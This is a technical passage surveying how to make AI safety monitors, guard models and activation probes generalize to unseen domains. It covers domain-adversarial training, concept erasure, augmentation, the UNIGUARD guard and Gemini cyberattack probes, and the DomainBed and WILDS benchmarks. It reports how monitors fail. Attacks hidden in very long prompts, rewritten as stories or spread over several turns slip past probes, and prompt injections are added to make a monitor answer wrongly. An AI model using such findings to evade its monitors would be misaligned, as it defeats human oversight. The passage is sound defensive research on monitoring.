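In Fomin's collection, 91% of the WildJailbreak prompts are malicious, compared with 30% of those in the safeguard dataset. If a monitor cannot distinguish these two sources, its error rates on the two add up to at least 61%, so it is wrong on at least 30.5% of the prompts in one of them.

In the extreme case, one dataset is entirely harmful and the other entirely harmless, so the domain and the label are the same variable. A monitor with the domain completely hidden would flag the same share of both datasets, which makes its recall equal to its false positive rate. In Fomin's collection, complete hiding would remove all the information that separates the all-malicious datasets from the all-harmless ones.

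Partial hiding has a smaller cost. Zhao and colleagues proved a bound that covers this case:

$$R_A+R_B\;\ge\;\tfrac{1}{2}\big(d_{JS}(Y)-d_{JS}(Z)\big)^2$$

Here $d_{JS}(Y)$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ranges from 0 to 1, between the two domains' class frequencies, and $d_{JS}(Z)$ is the same distance between their features. The bound applies when the features differ less than the class frequencies do, and the minimum total error rises as the features become more alike. When the domain is completely hidden, this bound is looser than Zhao and Gordon's, giving a minimum total error of 50% instead of 100% in the extreme case.

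Zhao and colleagues also trained domain-adversarial networks on three datasets of digit images that differ in how often each digit occurs. Accuracy on the target set rose quickly for about ten iterations and then slowly declined, even though accuracy on the source set kept improving, so a developer with no labelled target data would not know when to stop training.

Differences in class frequency cause the most trouble when a developer adapts a monitor to logged traffic. Suppose half of the training texts are harmful, but only one in a thousand logged texts is. If the method hides the domain completely, a monitor that is accurate on the training data will flag about half of ordinary traffic. Domain generalization aligns only the training domains, which have labels. Developers can therefore reweight the examples to give each domain the same class mix, as long as every domain contains both classes.

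### Aligning each class separately

Another remedy is to match features across domains separately for harmful and harmless texts. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls ordinary alignment "fundamentally flawed" when class frequencies differ between domains, and matches features within each class instead. Albuquerque and colleagues describe an earlier method that does this with a separate domain classifier for each class. Matching within classes removes the conflict with class frequencies, because a perfect monitor flags every harmful text and no harmless ones in every domain, whatever their proportions.

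Within-class alignment can also detect the format shortcut. The format looks harmful in 95% of harmful texts in A and 85% in B, so a domain classifier given only those texts can do better than guessing.

| Features kept | Best domain classifier, all texts | Best domain classifier, one class | Monitor's accuracy in training | Monitor's accuracy at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and intent | 53% | 55% | 90% | 10% |
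| Format alone | 50% | 55% | 90% | 10% |
| Intent alone | 50% | 50% | 80% | 80% |

Only intent alone passes the within-class test while still predicting the label, so a large enough $\alpha$ now favours the right feature.

When every domain has the same proportion of harmful texts, this condition implies the one IRM imposes. If a feature value is as common among harmful texts in one domain as in the other, and the same holds for harmless texts, then a text with that value is equally likely to be harmful in either domain. Like IRM, the method therefore keeps shortcuts that are equally strong in every training domain, and combinations of shortcuts whose variations cancel out.

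Moment matching compares summary statistics of the features and needs no domain classifier. With feature means $\mu$ and covariance matrices $C$, the CORAL penalty for two domains can take the form

$$\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|^2+\|C_A-C_B\|_F^2$$

A related method, maximum mean discrepancy, compares the averages of many nonlinear functions of the features across domains. These penalties are easier to optimize because they don't require training a second, opposing network, but they can fail in the same way as domain-adversarial training. If format is coded as +1 or −1, its mean is 0 and its variance is 1 in both domains, so CORAL does not penalize it. Among harmful texts, the mean of format is 0.9 in A and 0.7 in B, while the mean of intent is 0.6 in both. Within-class matching therefore penalizes format but not intent.

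Datasets with a single class limit this repair. An entirely harmful dataset has no harmless texts to compare with those in other datasets. In Fomin's collection, developers could align the malicious prompts across 12 datasets and the harmless ones across 11, but this would not remove a style that all the malicious sources share and the harmless ones lack. The malicious datasets also contain different kinds of attack, such as direct requests for weapons and instructions hidden in the output of a tool. Aligning them makes the network represent these attacks identically, which may discard the details it needs to recognize each kind.

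### Removing domain directions from activations

For a probe, the simplest version of the idea uses linear algebra. The developers train a linear classifier to predict the domain from the activations, take its weight vector scaled to length 1, $u$, and subtract the part of each activation vector $h$ that lies along it:

$$h' = h-(u^\top h)\,u$$

They then train the probe on $h'$ and apply the same subtraction at deployment. With many domains, they remove several directions. One way to do this is iterative nullspace projection, which trains a new classifier after each removal and removes its direction too. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) applies this procedure to deception itself, to test whether the concept can be repeatedly isolated and removed from a model's activations. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) uses a newer method, LEACE, to erase linear information about truth while changing the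 activations as little as possible.

Linear removal is closely related to moment matching. Once every domain has the same average activation, a linear classifier trained with the logistic loss cannot predict the domain better than a constant guess. A nonlinear classifier may still do better, so the method suits linear probes best.

Removing the difference between two domains' average activations can also damage the harm signal if harmful texts are more common in one domain. Suppose harm shifts the average activation by a vector $v$, and domain A is shifted from domain B by a perpendicular vector $u$ of the same length. If 91% of the texts in A and 30% of those in B are harmful, the domain averages differ by $u+0.61v$. Removing this direction deletes part of the harm signal and leaves part of the domain signal. Along what remains of $v$, harmless texts from B average 0 and harmful ones average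 1, but the averages for A are −0.61 and 0.39. A single threshold therefore separates harmful from harmless texts less well than it would along the original $v$. If the developers instead compute the difference between domains within each class, they get $u$ alone, and removing it leaves $v$ intact.

Even with balanced classes, $u$ and $v$ may not be perpendicular. Fomin found that 9.2% of a safety probe's weight vector, by length, lay within the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, compared with 0.4% for random sets of 16 directions. This suggests that safety information and dataset information partly overlap. In Fomin's tests, neither removing these directions nor domain-adversarial training closed the gap between familiar and unseen datasets.

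*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found a similar mixture of shared and separate directions for truth. It used LEACE to erase the directions that carry truth in one domain, such as definitions or fiction, and then trained new probes. Their performance fell by very different amounts across the other domains.

Removal works better when the unwanted information is largely separate from the task. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) erased gender from representations of short biographies with a method that also targets nonlinear information. Three kinds of classifier could then predict gender only 0.6 to 3.1 points better than always guessing the more common gender, while accuracy on the person's profession was still 73 to 75%.

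Hiding the domain also helped a hallucination detector. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) splits the representation of a model's answer so that the detector uses only the part orthogonal to the question. When trained on general-knowledge questions and tested on biomedical ones, this detector beat the strongest detector based on the full answer by more than 10 AUROC points on all four models. A version that added the question back did best when tested on the datasets it was trained on. So the topic of a question helps the detector on familiar data but misleads it on a new subject. The method removes the influence of the question, which developers can identify in each example, so it needs no domain labels and does not depend on the class mix of each dataset.

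### Uses on text safety classifiers

Among text safety tasks, hate-speech detection has the clearest record of using domain-adversarial training. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes the approach as widely used there to make classifiers ignore platform-specific signals. It cites MultiFOLD, which combines adversarial losses with a curriculum that orders the training examples. Hiding the domain is riskier for another shift the paper describes, between explicit and implied hate. Slurs mark a text as explicit, but they are also evidence of hate, so features that hide the style may lose this evidence. SIFT, the monitor of written reasoning, also uses domain-adversarial training, combined with IRM.

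Developers who have unlabelled data from the new domain may do better to have a larger model label it. In *Self-Train, Then Buy*, Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) trained a small BERT classifier on one hate-speech dataset and tested it on another, with a mean AUROC of 0.672 across all six ordered pairs of three datasets. They then had the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 label examples from the target dataset and fine-tuned BERT on the labels in which Llama was most confident. This raised the mean to 0.861 and beat four earlier unsupervised methods on every pair. Training BERT on its own confident predictions instead lowered the mean to 0.647. Llama may have seen these public datasets during its training, in which case its labels would be less accurate on new data.

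Their results also include an example of conflicting definitions. On the HateXplain dataset, 35.2% of Llama's confident labels disagreed with the human ones, and in 99% of these cases the post was hateful according to Llama but harmless according to the human labels. This kind of disagreement is part of the $\beta$ term of the bound, and aligning the features does not reduce it.

### Domains that a monitor can ignore

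The best domains to hide are ones that developers construct from the same cases. They might translate a set of conversations into several languages, place the same requests in the templates of several products, or have different language models write up the same scenarios. Every domain then has the same proportion of each class and the same kinds of harm, and the language, template or writing style is mostly irrelevant to the label.

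Kinds of harm are poor choices for the domains to hide from a monitor. If one dataset covers cyberattacks and another covers chemical weapons, the features that distinguish them include the ones that make each request dangerous. The same applies to product surfaces with different risks, since a request to run a command carries a different risk in a coding agent than in a homework helper.

Developers can test a proposed set of domains before hiding the domain from the monitor. They can train one classifier on all the domains and check its error in each, because a high error that persists with a flexible classifier suggests that the definitions of harm conflict. They can also train a classifier to predict the domain from the harmful texts alone and examine which features it uses. Hiding the domain is reasonable if this classifier relies on greetings or formatting, but if it relies on the type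 of attack, developers should leave that information in.

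## Do augmentation and more varied training data help?

Augmentation and more varied training data help when the new data contain the kind of variation that will appear after deployment, and they usually do little about other kinds. Developers who have the same cases in several languages or templates can add every version to the training data and train with ERM, without having to hide those differences from the monitor. This form of data augmentation needs no new objective or domain labels.

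### A stated invariance

To augment a dataset, a developer chooses transformations, such as moving a request into an email, and assumes that they leave the correct label unchanged. Training then minimizes the average loss over altered copies:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\ell\big(f(T(x_i)),\, y_i\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_T$ is the average over randomly chosen transformations $T$. IRM has to infer from the differences between domains which features to ignore. With augmentation, the developer decides.

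In the example with intent and format, the developers could toss a coin to decide whether each training text gets a harmful-looking or harmless-looking format. Format then agrees with the label half the time, so it carries no information about the label and ERM uses only intent. A more cautious developer might keep the originals and add one copy of each in a random format. In this larger dataset, format agrees with the label 70% of the time and intent 80%. The monitor now follows intent when the two conflict, but format still affects its scores.

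| Training data | Format agrees with the label | Accuracy at deployment | AUROC at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 90% | 10% | 0.15 |
| Originals plus one random-format copy of each | 70% | 80% | 0.67 |
| Random format for every text | 50% | 80% | 0.80 |

The remaining influence of format matters to an operator who can tolerate few false alarms. If the operator flags only texts in which both features indicate harm, the monitor trained with one random copy per text catches only 8% of harmful texts at deployment and wrongly flags 18% of harmless ones, the same as with no augmentation.

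Unlike IRM and group DRO, this method can work when each dataset has only one class, because rewriting creates the missing combinations, such as attacks that look like office emails. But developers have to know which feature is the shortcut and be able to change it. They also have to treat both classes alike, because if a language model rewrites only the harmful texts, its typical phrasing becomes a new shortcut.

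It can be hard to judge whether a transformation preserves the label. "Forward this file to the following address" is an ordinary request when a user types it, but it may be an attack when it appears in a web page that an agent is reading, so moving text between these positions can change the label. Rewriting can also remove the harm by accident. Kramár and colleagues faced this problem when they had Gemini 2.5 Pro turn cyberattack requests into stories for a test set. They counted a rewritten request as a successful attack only if Gemini's answer was at least as harmful as the answer a version without safety training gave to the original request.

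### Typos, paraphrases and translations

The simplest transformations edit the surface of a text. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes a guard model from the software company ServiceNow whose training data include typos, digits in place of letters, paraphrases and reordered sentences. These edits seldom change the label, but they cover little of the difference between, say, a chat message and an AI agent's log.

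Augmentation and more varied training data can still help. *Baszta* (2026) presents a safety classifier for Polish and compares versions with the same hyperparameters. Augmentation more than doubled the number of out-of-distribution texts about crime that scored above the threshold. This number measures only recall, so a model that gave every text a higher score would raise it too. Choosing the model with the best in-distribution score would have meant choosing the worst one for out-of-distribution data.

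Paraphrases change more of the text and are more likely to change its meaning. *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation* (Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea, 2025) compared two ways of producing them. The first, back-translation, translates a prompt from English into another language, such as German or Russian, and back. The second had a language model replace the harmful phrases with others that kept the malicious intent, and lightly paraphrase the rest.

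The researchers trained a small classifier on 200 or 2,000 labelled prompts from the WildGuard dataset and used the rest of the dataset without labels. The method shown here, FixMatch, has the classifier predict the label of a lightly altered prompt. If the classifier is confident, it learns to give the same label to a heavily altered copy. The table gives F1 scores on WildGuard and on two datasets not used in training.

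| Training | WildGuard | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 labels only | 0.748 | 0.531 | 0.642 |
| 200 labels, back-translation | 0.746 | 0.544 | 0.546 |
| 200 labels, model rewrites | 0.783 | 0.544 | 0.670 |
| 2,000 labels only | 0.828 | 0.659 | 0.769 |
| 2,000 labels, back-translation | 0.846 | 0.628 | 0.749 |
| 2,000 labels, model rewrites | 0.854 | 0.595 | 0.776 |

With 200 labels, back-translation reduced F1 on Aegis 2.0 by almost 10 points, while the rewrites raised it by about 3. Dinută and colleagues found that back-translation often changed a prompt too little or, with languages like Russian, changed it completely. With 2,000 labels, both methods improved the score on WildGuard but lowered it on the OpenAI dataset, and the rewrites lowered it more. A reworded WildGuard prompt keeps its topic and a label based on WildGuard's definition of harm, so training on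 more such prompts can fit the classifier more closely to that dataset.

Developers can also train for consistency directly. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trains guard models to give the same score to all paraphrases of a text. When the guard's scores differ, the method trains it toward a single target that is more conservative than their simple average. No human has to label the paraphrases. However, a guard can be consistent and still be wrong about every paraphrase, so it also needs training on correct labels.

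### Lookalikes with the opposite label

Developers can also weaken a shortcut by changing the harmful part of an example and keeping everything else, which changes the label but not the format. If the developers in the running example wrote such a counterpart for every training text, format would agree with the label in 90% of the originals and 10% of the counterparts. That is half of the cases overall, so relying on format would no longer help ERM fit the training data.

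*SafetyPairs* (2025) applies this idea to images by editing an unsafe image just enough to make it safe under a given policy. It trained linear probes on the features of small image models, using 2 to 32 original examples per class. Adding the safe counterparts improved the probes' performance on held-out images. The benefit should be greatest with so few examples, because a small sample leaves many accidental differences between the classes.

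For text, this could mean changing a request to make a bomb into one to make bread, as Wang and colleagues did to test their probes. The training data for Google's Gemini probes include a related kind of example: harmless security questions that resemble attacks. One is about how attackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. Such questions are realistic, but they may differ from the attacks in more than intent because experts wrote and labelled them separately.

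### Learned transformations

When developers cannot describe the variation between domains, they can try to learn it. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, calls this model-based domain generalization. A generative model $G$ learns from the training domains how to redraw an image from one domain in the style of another. The classifier then has to give nearly the same prediction for both versions:

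$$\min_f \; R(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) \approx f\big(G(x, e)\big) \;\text{ for every domain } e$$

Robey's tests included tissue slides, satellite images and Colored MNIST, and the dissertation reports state-of-the-art results in medical imaging and image classification.

The method works only if $G$ learns to change the right features. In the example with intent and format, half of the texts in each domain have a harmful-looking format, so a generative model trained on unlabelled texts would be unlikely to learn to change the format, and the monitor would keep relying on the shortcut. Domain-adversarial training has the same weakness. A language model can rewrite text in almost any style without training on the domains, but the developer has to specify the right one.

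### One case in several formats

A guard model trained on chat may later have to judge the records of AI agents, which contain tool calls, search results and messages between programs. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, prepared a small guard for this by having a language model rewrite 1,000 cases from public safety datasets. Each case could become a prompt, a response, a conversation, the trace of one agent, or the trace of several agents working together. This produced 8,482 texts, most of them agent traces. The researchers told the language model to write new content and to base the label on what the agent did, so the versions of a case differ in more than format.

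The guard has 0.6 billion parameters and started from the smallest Qwen3Guard model. Besides the usual classification loss, Pham and colleagues used a contrastive loss, which pulls together the representations of texts that share a case and a label. For a text $i$ and another version $p$ of the same case, it is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(r_i^\top r_p / t)}{\sum_{a} \exp(r_i^\top r_a / t)}$$

where $r_i$ is the representation of text $i$, scaled to length 1, $t$ is a constant, and the sum runs over the other texts in the batch. The loss is small when the two versions are much closer to each other than to the other texts. A further loss term discourages the guard from being more confident about one version than its accuracy on the others justifies.

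The guard was tested on ATBench, whose agent traces have an unfamiliar layout, and on two benchmarks that supply a written policy with each case. The main training data contained no such policies.

| Training | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3Guard model | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 | 23.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the recast cases | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 | 55.7 |
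| Full method | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 | 68.7 |

The varied data alone account for 32 of the 45 points gained. The contrastive loss accounts for the rest, since removing the confidence term left the average F1 almost unchanged. F1 on ordinary prompts and responses fell by only 0.35 points.

These gains look larger than they are because the original model flagged almost nothing on two of the benchmarks. If 42% of the examples in PolicyGuardBench are violations, as in the data that Wen and colleagues described, a guard that flags everything has an F1 of 59. The full method scores only about six points higher than that, and ordinary fine-tuning scores below 59. Some of the improvement may therefore come from flagging more agent traces rather than ranking them better, two effects that AUROC would separate.

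Removing one format at a time gives a better idea of which data mattered. Without the single-agent traces, F1 fell by 4.1 points on ATBench and 4.3 on PolicyGuardBench. Removing the prompts, responses or conversations lowered F1 by less than half a point on every benchmark, probably because the original model already handled those formats well.

Pham and colleagues also tried replacing the contrastive loss. Requiring similar predictions for all versions of a case worked almost as well, with an average F1 of 68.4. A loss that pulled all unsafe texts toward one point and all safe texts toward another scored only 49.6, worse than ordinary fine-tuning. This supports the concern that aligning different kinds of attack with one another can discard information a monitor needs.

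The confidence term helped in a different way, by keeping the share of cases the guard decided itself more stable across domains. The researchers chose a confidence threshold at which the guard would decide at least 80% of their development cases and pass on the rest. On the three benchmarks, the guard then decided 73 to 78% of cases, compared with 34 to 42% for a version trained without the term. This stability would help an operator who cannot choose a new threshold for each domain.

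Pham and colleagues say their results concern new interfaces and do not show robustness to new tools, policies, areas of harm or ways for groups of agents to fail. The training traces are also synthetic and may be simpler than real ones.

### Long prompts and Google's Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues compared training on more varied data with changing the probe itself. Their probes use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team deliberately left several kinds of data out of training.

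| Test data | Related training data |
|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | Traffic from a different Google product |
| Short attack requests and harmless security questions | Other examples of the same kinds |
| Conversations that become malicious over several turns | 41 synthetic attacks |
| Attacks and harmless requests among whole code repositories | None |
| Attacks altered by published jailbreaks | None |
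| Attacks rewritten as stories | None |

Length caused the largest failure. A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts, because a few suspicious tokens hardly change an average over 900,000. The standard remedy is an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. With $z_j$ for the activation at token $j$ after a small neural network, one part of the probe (a head) computes

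$$\frac{\sum_j \exp(q^\top z_j)\; v^\top z_j}{\sum_j \exp(q^\top z_j)}$$

where $v$ scores the tokens and $q$ sets their weights. The probe adds up the results of several heads.

Learned weights can still be too small to make an attack stand out in a long prompt. Suppose an attack has 50 tokens and each gets about 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. The attack has over 99% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt, but only about 14% in a 900,000-token prompt. Training on short prompts would not teach the probe to weight the attack tokens more heavily than this. The attention probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts missed 87.9% of the long-context attacks.

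Adding long prompts to the training data for the same kind of probe reduced this to 1.3%, but training cost 22 times as much because the activations of prompts with up to a million tokens do not fit in the training hardware's memory.

The team then changed how the probe combines tokens. Its MultiMax rule replaces the weighted average with the highest token score for each head:

$$\sum_{h} \max_j \; v_h^\top z_j$$

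Harmless text can no longer dilute an attack, but a longer prompt is more likely to contain a token with a misleadingly high score. A probe trained with attention and then switched to this rule caught every long-context attack but also flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts. The team prefers a compromise that computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average.

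| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe, short data | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, long data added | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Window probe, short data | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Window probe with MultiMax rule at test time, short data | 1.7% | 1.9% | 22.0% | 23.0% |
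| Probe found by AlphaEvolve | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The new rules closed most of the gap without any long prompts in the probes' training data. They build in an invariance the probes would otherwise have learned from augmentation, that an attack is still harmful when surrounded by harmless text. This worked because the designers knew which shift to expect and could design the architecture for it. On public datasets with no such shift, the ordinary attention probe was among the best.

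The AlphaEvolve probe is weaker evidence that probes can learn from short data alone, because the scores that guided its design included results on some long prompts. AlphaEvolve is a Google system that uses a language model to modify a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and produced rules similar to MultiMax on its own.

Adding long prompts had much less effect on the other failures. The attention probe still missed 29% of multi-turn attacks and 36% of attacks rewritten as stories. The training data did at least include 41 synthetic examples of multi-turn attacks, but that may be too few. Every monitor missed at least a fifth of the story attacks unless it also raised many false alarms.

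Random starting weights also affect how well a probe performs. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times and kept the probe with the lowest error on validation data, which contained no long prompts in the main experiments. Of the 100 probes, the one that did best on the test data was often much better than the one they kept. They suggest that a better mix of validation data could narrow this difference, so varied data may help in selecting probes as well as training them.

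A cascade uses a language model to make up for some of the probe's weaknesses. When the probe passed the 8% of prompts it was least certain about to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weighted error was lower than for either model alone, although the error bars were wide. With other thresholds, a cascade of a probe and Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. But the language model only receives prompts the probe is uncertain about, so it can't correct the probe when the probe gives a new kind of attack a confidently low score.

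### Training on a neighbouring task

Developers who have little data from the target domain often have plenty from a related one. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Sam Martin and Fabien Roger fine-tuned Qwen3 models to answer classification questions with a single token. Training on conversations about cyberattacks improved the models' monitoring of AI agents 75% as much as training on agent transcripts did. Even the agent transcripts used for training came from different test environments than those used for evaluation.

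Martin and Roger also mixed the two kinds of data. Performance on the agent transcripts was still improving when the training set had 14 cyberattack conversations for every agent transcript. This is likely because each example came with its own question, so the model could learn to answer questions about harm in general rather than only to detect cyberattacks.

Some of the benefit may be unrelated to harm, because practice at giving yes-or-no answers can look like transfer between domains. In a second test, models had to spot reasoning about a hidden maths problem in answers to biology questions, and a model trained on film reviews did surprisingly well. Martin and Roger attribute this partly to the original model's very poor calibration on that dataset.

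They also added prompt injections to the users' messages in the cyberattack conversations. These were instructions meant to make the monitor itself give the wrong answer. The resulting monitor resisted similar injections in an AI agent's messages better, so the robustness carried over to a new position and a new domain. However, the gain depended on the learning rate, and a well-chosen learning rate came close to the same result without any injections in the training data.

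Training on a single task caused two kinds of failure, which Martin and Roger call overflowing and sticking. In a case of overflowing, a model trained to answer whether a conversation involved a cyberattack also began to answer yes for chemical weapons and misinformation. Sticking occurs when familiar data come with a new question. One model kept flagging harm when it should have said whether the user was French. A shortcut can explain both failures, because if every training conversation comes with the same question, the model can get all the answers right without reading the question.

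To fix both failures, the researchers followed the classification training with general instruction-following training. This largely removed the failures and only slightly reduced accuracy on the original task. In one experiment, shuffling the two datasets together left the classification examples with almost no influence on the loss, because the 3,000 classification examples supplied 3,000 answer tokens while the 200,000 instruction examples supplied about 800 million. Training on classification first and instructions afterwards preserved the benefit, as did giving the classification examples a much larger weight.

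The experiments mostly used one family of models and a small set of tasks. Martin and Roger also chose the learning rate by performance on the agent test data, which a developer facing an unseen domain could not do. But they tuned it for the model trained on agent transcripts, so this probably did not favour the models trained on other domains.

### Changing the rules instead of the text

Another remedy for sticking is to keep the conversation the same and change the question. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) did this for a model that scores how safe a response is under a written policy. For each training conversation, a language model proposed one new rule that the response would break and another that it would not. The researchers added these rules to the policy, removed others at random, and relabeled the response under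 the new policy. The same response could therefore be safe under one policy and unsafe under another, so the model had to read the policy to score it correctly.

They also trained the model without this augmentation and kept the rest of the method the same, so the comparison is one of the clearest tests of augmentation in a safety classifier.

| Test data | F1 with policy augmentation | F1 without |
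|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (familiar) | 0.911 | 0.910 |
| WildGuardMix (familiar) | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| CoSApien (unseen policies) | 0.946 | 0.815 |
| DynaBench (unseen policies) | 0.758 | 0.692 |

The augmentation made almost no difference on familiar data, so a developer who tested only on those datasets would have had no reason to keep it. On unseen policies, it raised F1 by 13 and 7 points. Some of this gain could come from the amount of data, because the altered policies added about 260,000 training examples, but more data of the usual kind would probably have improved scores on familiar data too. CoSApien also has only 200 prompts.

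Datasets define "unsafe" differently, a problem that feature alignment cannot solve. Including the policy in the input addresses this, because two datasets can then give similar texts different labels without contradicting each other. The developers have to write down each dataset's policy, and the monitor has to be able to read it, which rules out a simple probe on a conversation's activations.

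### Choosing what to vary

The number of sources in a dataset is a poor guide to its variety, and new sources add little if they vary in the same ways as the existing ones. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which presents guard models for AI agents, compares combinations of training data. The full combination generalized best, but on the project's own benchmarks it was only one or two points ahead of the alternatives.

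Adding training data aimed at one benchmark does little for performance on others. When Pham and colleagues added examples with written policies from the PolicyGuardBench training set, F1 on that benchmark rose from 64.8 to 70.3. It rose by less than half a point on ATBench and DynaBench, even though DynaBench also tests whether a guard can follow a written policy. Using a larger model did not make up for missing data. The 8-billion-parameter version of their guard scored within about a point of the small one on all three benchmarks.

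Varied training data helps least when a monitor needs different evidence in the new domain. A request for malware has the same content in another language or inside a code repository, so a monitor can learn to recognize it there. Sandbagging and a false statement about history may have no content in common. That would explain why training on a wider mix of lies did not help Anthropic's lie detectors with new types of lies, while deception probes trained on several writing styles worked well on new styles.

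To check whether varied training data helps a monitor handle variations it hasn't seen, developers can leave out one transformation at a time. If they have the same cases written as chats, emails, code comments and agent logs, they can train on three formats and test on the fourth. A small drop in performance suggests that the monitor has learned to ignore format in general, while a large drop suggests that it has learned only the formats it saw and will need examples of the next new one.

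## What did DomainBed and WILDS find, and would it hold for monitors?

DomainBed and WILDS, two benchmarks from 2020, found that carefully tuned ERM usually did as well on unseen domains as methods designed for domain generalization. ERM may be just as hard to beat for monitors, but it could still be inadequate. Both benchmarks mostly measure performance under natural shifts. A monitor has to catch rare attacks with few false alarms, often trains on datasets that each contain only one class, and faces people trying to evade it.

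### DomainBed

Before DomainBed, researchers chose their own datasets, networks and tuning procedures for each new method, so a method could look better because its inventors had tuned it more carefully. For DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran nine methods under identical conditions on seven image datasets. Two of the datasets, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, contain handwritten digits, and the domains in Rotated MNIST are six angles of rotation. The other five contain natural domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, or pictures from different wildlife cameras.

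For each dataset, DomainBed trained networks on all the domains but one, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for every domain. It tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method and test domain. It ran the whole experiment three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

The reported accuracy then depends on which of the 20 models one keeps. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules:

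- Training-domain validation sets aside a fifth of the data from each training domain and keeps the model with the highest accuracy on the pooled set. It assumes that the new domain resembles the training domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains several models per setting, each without one of the training domains, and keeps the setting with the best average accuracy on the missing domains. It assumes that all domains are random draws from one population.
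- Oracle selection keeps the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the test domain. A developer facing an unseen domain has no such data, but the result shows how much a better choice could gain.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a method incomplete without a selection rule. IRM with weight $\lambda = 0$ is the same as ERM, and so is domain-adversarial training with weight $\alpha = 0$, so neither method is fully specified until someone chooses the weight. Choosing it requires an assumption about how the new domain relates to the old ones, which is the problem the method was meant to solve.

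The table gives average accuracy on unseen domains. The last column shows later results that Eastwood and colleagues report for the five natural datasets, using training-domain validation. Mixup blends pairs of examples from different domains, along with their labels, and trains on the blends. Group DRO uses the domains as its groups here.

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle | Later results, five datasets |
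|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% | 63.3% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% | 61.6% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% | 60.9% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% | |
| Domain-adversarial training within classes | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% | |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% | 64.6% |
| Mixup | 67.1% | 63.6% | 69.0% | 63.4% |

In the original study, no method beat ERM by more than one point under any of the three rules. In the later results, CORAL leads by 1.3 points. IRM and group DRO fall behind in those results mainly because of the DomainNet dataset, where they score 33.9% and 33.3% against ERM's 40.9%.

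ERM also beat the best published result on all four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared the two. They credit a larger network, careful tuning and strong data augmentation, and they accept that some rival methods might improve with the same changes.

Colored MNIST is the exception, and the only one of the seven datasets in which the relation between a feature and the label changes by design. IRM reached 70.2% there and ERM 58.5% with oracle selection, but they scored 51.8% and 52.0% with training-domain validation. IRM could therefore produce a model that relied less on color, but a developer using validation data from the training domains would have discarded it. Leave-one-domain-out validation did even worse, at 36.3% for IRM and 34.2% for ERM. Each run has only two training domains, so leaving one out gives IRM no differences between domains to learn from.

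IRM's small lead over ERM in the oracle column comes entirely from this dataset. On the other six datasets, IRM's oracle average is 1.8 points lower than ERM's.

Researchers also have to choose when to apply the penalty. In Eastwood and colleagues' runs on Colored MNIST, IRM scored 52.5% when trained from random weights and 69.7% when some ordinary ERM training came first.

### Real shifts in WILDS

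Koh and colleagues built WILDS because robustness to artificial shifts, such as recolored digits, may not carry over to the shifts deployed systems face. Its ten datasets come from practical problems, and many have far more domains than DomainBed's datasets do. For example, the domains in one are 323 wildlife cameras, and in another they are 8,421 code repositories. The researchers chose hyperparameters on a separate set of domains, such as cameras that appear in neither the training nor the test data.

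The table shows six of the nine datasets with unseen domains. The first column of scores is for ERM on familiar data, and the others are for unseen domains.

| Task and new domain | ERM, in-distribution | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species, new cameras (F1) | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Tumours, new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Genetic changes in cells, new batches | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
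| Land use, later years (worst region) | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Review ratings, new reviewers (10th percentile) | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Code completion, new repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

ERM had the best score on eight of the nine datasets, and CORAL beat it on the wildlife cameras. Some of the differences are within the variation between runs, but IRM's shortfalls on the cell and camera images are far larger than that variation. Group DRO helped only on the tenth dataset, the toxic comments, and most of that gain came from balancing the classes.

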